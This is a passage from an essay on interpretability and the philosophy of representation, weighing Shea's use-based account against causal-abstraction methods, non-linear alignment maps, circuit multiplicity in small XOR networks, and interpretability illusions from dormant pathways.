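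The network still adds correctly on each of these readings, because a + b = c exactly when ua + ub = uc. Multiplying by u preserves sums and, since 113 is prime, never maps two different numbers to the same one.

Interventions don't help us choose between the readings. Suppose the inputs are 50 and 70, and we replace the internal state for 70 with the state for 80.

| | Ordinary reading | Reading with u = 2 |
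|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 50 and 70 | 100 and 27 |
| Output before the intervention | 7 | 14 |
| Second number after the intervention | 80 | 47 |
| Predicted output | 17 | 34 |

The two readings predict the same output under different numbers, because the output that stands for 34 when u = 2 is the one we ordinarily call 17. The same is true of all 112 readings and of every intervention, because each reading makes the same prediction with the numbers renamed.

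Addition does rule out nearly all other pairings of states with numbers. We cannot raise every number by 1, for example, because 8 + 6 = 14 would become 9 + 7 = 15, which is false. Of the more than 10¹⁸⁴ ways to pair 113 states with 113 numbers, only 112 preserve addition.

The ordinary reading doesn't even make the network's circles look tidier. On that reading, successive numbers are at least 14 places apart on all five circles. On the circle where they are exactly 14 places apart, taking u = 14 puts the numbers in order from 0 to 112, as on a clock face.

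A use of the outputs can break the tie if it succeeds on only one reading. Suppose a warehouse keeps parcels on a carousel with 113 slots. The carousel turns twice, and the network adds the two turns so that a mechanical arm can follow a parcel to its new place. In one warehouse, input n corresponds to a turn of n slots, and output n moves the arm n slots. In a second warehouse with different gears, input n corresponds to a turn of 2n slots, and output n moves the arm 2n slots. If the inputs are 8 and 6, the first carousel has turned 8 and then 6 slots, and its arm moves 14. The second has turned 16 and then 12, and its arm moves 28. Both arms reach their parcels, so this use does not break the tie.

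On a use-based account, the same internal state stands for a turn of 8 slots in the first warehouse and 16 in the second. Yet the two networks can be exact copies that respond identically to every intervention. The difference is in the gears, so researchers can find it only by looking at where the inputs come from and what the outputs do. The tram that delivers parcels around a ring is a simpler case of the same problem.

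The original network had no gears. Its training rewarded the right output symbol for each pair of input symbols, and all 112 readings count the same symbols as right. Its trainers meant the symbols as ordinary numbers, but Shea wants to explain meaning that doesn't come from an outside interpreter. He says the word "cat" plausibly means cats because people take it to mean that, but explaining the meaning of their thoughts in the same way would lead to a regress. The network's symbols seem to be like the word "cat". We can call one of them "8" by convention, but the network's use of it supports only the claim that it has a certain place in a system of sums.

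### Candidates that coincide in every case tested

Two quite different domains can be just as hard to tell apart. Williams's comparison of two structures helps only if the structures differ for some of the items tested.

Suppose an office trains a network on pension applications, all dated 31 December 2020, and approves everyone aged 67 or over. Those are exactly the people born in 1953 or earlier. The network's activations put the applicants in order of age, which is also the reverse order of their birth years. Any change to the activations that reorders the applicants, such as swapping two of them, affects the match with age and the match with birth year equally, so no such change can show which match explains the network's success.

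We can learn more from new cases. Someone born in 1960 is 60 at the end of 2020 and 70 at the end of 2030. If the network still rejects this person at the later date, it responds to the year of birth regardless of the date. But that does not settle whether the network misrepresents the person's age or correctly represents their year of birth.

On Shea's account, the answer depends on why the training answers were right. If the office pays pensions because people are old, age explains the network's success directly, and year of birth explains it only because it correlated with age in 2020. In that case, the network misrepresents something when it rejects the applicant in 2030. If the scheme compensates a particular generation for something that happened to it, year of birth explains the success directly, and the rejection is correct. A researcher who has only the activations and the outputs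 can't tell which case holds, but there is still a fact about it, which depends on the purpose of the scheme.

There could also be no fact that settles whether the model is about age or year of birth. Suppose the office wrote its rule both ways, "aged 67 or over today, and so born in 1953 or earlier", had no reason to prefer either version, and closed the scheme that evening. Age and year of birth would then explain the network's success equally well, and further research would not favour either.

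If an attempt to tell two candidate contents apart fails, a use-based theorist should not conclude from that alone that the content is indeterminate, because the fact that distinguishes them may lie outside the network. But if both explain success equally well, the theorist should attribute only what they share. In the pension case, the theorist should say only that the network orders applicants from older to younger. Shea accepts some indeterminacy, so his view allows this answer, which is better than choosing the candidate that is easier to describe.

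*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a reason to keep looking for new cases. It describes a hypothetical child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the two pairs are alike in this respect. If she can do the same with arrows pointing up and down, this supports the view that she has an internal state for sameness in general. If she can't, the state represents at best sameness within a limited domain. On Shea's account, her performance with arrows is evidence about the mechanism behind her earlier successes, but it doesn't change what those successes depended on.

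### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

A flexible alignment map can match activations to the variables of an algorithm even in a system that seems to work quite differently.

The natural algorithm for the two-pair task checks each pair separately and then compares the results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a circuit for this task with only two internal states. One state records whether the first pair matches, but nothing later in the circuit depends on it. The other computes the final answer in one step from all four objects and passes it to the output.

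No part of this circuit checks the second pair separately. But we can always work out from the two states whether the second pair matches, because the answer is "yes" exactly when the pairs are alike.

| Record for the first pair | Final answer | What we can infer about the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Yes | Match |
| Match | No | No match |
| No match | Yes | No match |
| No match | No | Match |

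If the alignment map is allowed to combine the two states in this way, the circuit implements the natural algorithm. But the interventions become strange, because to make the circuit behave as if the first pair matched, we have to both change the record and rewire the other state so that it responds only to the second pair.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves how far such flexibility can go. Its maps convert a layer's activations into another list of numbers of the same length, and can convert that list back. Separate parts of the new list stand for the algorithm's variables. To change a variable, researchers convert the activations, replace the part for that variable with its value from another input, convert the result back and run the later layers.

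The theorem says that for any algorithm, some map of this kind makes every such swap have exactly the effect the algorithm predicts. It rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
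- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the result holds because a swap usually combines parts in a way that no single input does. The map can turn this new combination into any activations we like, so we can choose ones that lead to the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting, in which a program fits its examples perfectly by exploiting their details.

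The theorem does not cover networks that fail the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested some of these. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then describes Kristi giving something to someone. The model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was the first or second person introduced. They looked for this variable in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights.

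Only the models with at least 160 million weights learned the task. But with a sufficiently complex map, swaps had the predicted effect 100 per cent of the time even in untrained models, whose weights were still random. On the two-pair task, which has only two possible answers, swaps using the most complex maps had the predicted effect over 80 per cent of the time in untrained networks.

An untrained model cannot work out who received the gift. But its activations still carry information about the sentence, and the researchers had trained the map to produce the algorithm's answers, so the map most likely did the task itself.

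Simpler maps gave more informative results. Those that could only rotate or reflect the activations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and otherwise their scores roughly followed the model's own progress. Limiting researchers to such maps reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even these maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that they too can partly learn the task.

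Testing on new examples can also expose a bad map. One complex map had low accuracy on names absent from its training data, so it had evidently learned something about the particular names rather than a general way of finding the giver's position.

### Two replies to the theorem

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that a network implements every algorithm that can be found in it with some map. Anyone who has the map can control the network as the algorithm predicts, and the paper treats this as enough for implementation in a minimal sense. But it denies that every such algorithm *explains* what the network does.

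According to the paper, researchers rarely want to explain only the inputs they have tested. They also want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after more training, and the task itself often has no sharp boundary. An algorithm helps with these questions only if the network will process new cases the same way as old ones, which is more likely if the map picks out states that are "native" (the paper's word) to how the system works. For example, Huang and colleagues used linear maps to find variables in language models, and those variables helped predict how well the models would do when a question about prices switched to another currency.

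The paper adds that Sutter and colleagues found complex maps very hard to learn. That was true of only one of their three algorithms for the two-pair task, the one that copies the first object before computing the answer. For the other two, complex maps did very well in trained networks. The failure with new names better supports the paper's reply, because it shows that a map can fit the tested cases and still be useless for predicting others.

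Shea's theory excludes such maps for a different reason. It requires later processing to be sensitive to a relation that exists independently of that processing. In the circuit that never checks the second pair, the relation between the record and the final answer reveals whether the pair matches, but nothing in the circuit responds to that relation. The maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem fail the independence requirement, because they define the relations between activations partly by the outputs that follow. The disordered code for bee dances failed for the same reason.

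The replies agree about these cases, but the paper's standard depends partly on what people want to predict. Shea's standard is more suitable for deciding what a network represents because it depends on facts about the system. The disadvantage of Shea's standard is that it doesn't specify how complicated a genuine relation may be. In some small networks that repeat sequences of symbols, the direction of an activation stores the identity of a symbol and its size stores the symbol's position. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss this, even though later processing could respond systematically to both direction and size.

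The two standards can work together. If a map predicts the effects of interventions on new inputs, and the same method fails on an untrained network, the map probably reflects something the trained network does, so its predictive success is evidence of the kind of sensitivity Shea requires. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that Shea argued in 2007 for attributing representations only where they play a central part in how a network generalizes.

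### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers can find competing explanations even with simple maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list the possible explanations.

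They first found 85 *circuits*, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they then counted the ways to interpret its units as logic gates, such as "both inputs are 1" or "at least one input is 1". There were 535.8 on average per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units whose activations could stand for the algorithms' internal variables. They found 159 matches that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

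In these counts, Méloux and colleagues treated interpretations that differ only in their labels as one. For example, if a unit separates "both inputs are 1" from all other cases, strong activity could mean "both" or, with the labels reversed, "not both". They also left out interpretations of a circuit in which several units together form one gate.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. In another network, which told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

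The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, although the decline levelled off after about four functions. This fits Shea's expectation that more complicated systems leave less indeterminacy, but the networks were tiny, and thousands of explanations remained.

The figure of 85 circuits overstates the difficulty for a use-based account, because a circuit may be able to compute XOR by itself and still contribute little when the whole network is running. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which would require researchers to show that the parts they leave out make no difference. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more unit.

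The explanations also differ mainly over how and where the network computes XOR, and all of them give the inputs and outputs the same meaning. They leave a researcher unsure what a particular hidden unit stands for, but they don't cast doubt on what the network as a whole computes.

### Pathways that are normally inactive

An intervention can also produce the expected output by a route the network never normally takes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that outputs its input unchanged. The network copies the input to units 1 and 3, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 1 has no effect on it.

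Suppose we suspect that the *sum* of units 1 and 2 carries the number through the network. The sum is 3 when the input is 3, and 7 when the input is 7. To test this, we run the network on 3 and raise the sum to 7 by adding 2 to each of the two units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Input 3, after the intervention | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

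The output becomes 7, as the hypothesis predicts. But in every normal run, unit 3 alone carries the number. The sum varies with the input only because of unit 1, which has no effect on the output. It can change the output only through unit 2, which is constant in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues call unit 1 "disconnected" and unit 2 "dormant". A direction that combines a disconnected part with a dormant part can pass the test even though the network doesn't use it.

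The researchers found something similar in the language model GPT-2 Small, using the task of naming who received a gift. An automatic search found a single direction in one layer that seemed to carry the order of the two names. They swapped activations between sentences that differed only in this order and measured how much the model's preference for the right name shrank. A score of 100 per cent means the preference disappeared on average, and a higher score means the model preferred the wrong name.

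| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in the preference |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| A direction in the model's residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Swapping one direction had a large effect, which is suspicious because swapping the entire layer, which includes that direction, had almost none. Makelov and colleagues propose checking a direction by removing its disconnected part, which the next set of weights cancels out. Removing this part should make little difference because it cannot affect the output, but doing so eliminated most of the suspicious direction's effect. The effect survived for the other direction, which came from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results and from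 which later layers take their input.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that seem perfectly good. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that if we measure the three-unit network's activations along different axes, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the number, and other directions become the "disconnected" and "dormant" ones. They think the language model is different because the new axes would have to mix activations from separate components.

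A use-based account depends on what happened when the network succeeded. A pathway that was inactive on all those occasions does not help explain them, even if an intervention can later use it to steer the output. An intervention that has little effect can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues cite research by McGrath and colleagues on language models in which other components take over when researchers disable one, so the output hardly changes even though it previously depended on the disabled component.

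### Activations that no input produces

The intervention left the network's three units at 5, 2 and 3. No input produces that combination, because units 1 and 3 are always equal in normal runs. Yet the intervention seemed cautious, because it set the sum of units 1 and 2 to 7, a value that a normal input can produce.

Researchers often restrict swaps to values from real inputs, as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes. This keeps the swapped part within its normal range, but the part may not fit with the rest of the activations. Sutter and colleagues' theorem depends on this possible mismatch, since it applies even when every swapped value comes from a real input.

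Unfamiliar activations can disrupt the later layers without triggering any particular pathway, as may have happened when Chen and colleagues moved cities far from their true coordinates. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the changed activations stay within the network's normal range. Makelov and colleagues compared one layer's output before and after their swap and found that the swap had taken it outside that range.

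Controls such as Liu and Chen's random and wrong-target changes also help, because some of them should have produced the same result if unfamiliar activations were enough to cause it. A network that then predicts a sensible path for several steps is also unlikely to be merely malfunctioning.

Rejecting every intervention that produces unfamiliar activations would be a mistake, because tests of systematic sensitivity often have to leave the normal range, as with the new strengths for the train controllers and the impossible Othello boards.

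We need to know whether later processing uses the same mechanism for the new activations as for the old ones. In the three-unit network, we can test this by holding unit 2 at 0, its value in all normal runs, and repeating the intervention. The output then stays at 3, so the earlier change to 7 came entirely from the dormant unit. If we hold unit 2 at 0 and change unit 3 from 3 to 7, the output still becomes 7. In a larger network, researchers could similarly hold fixed whatever does not vary in normal runs and check whether their intervention still has the same effect.
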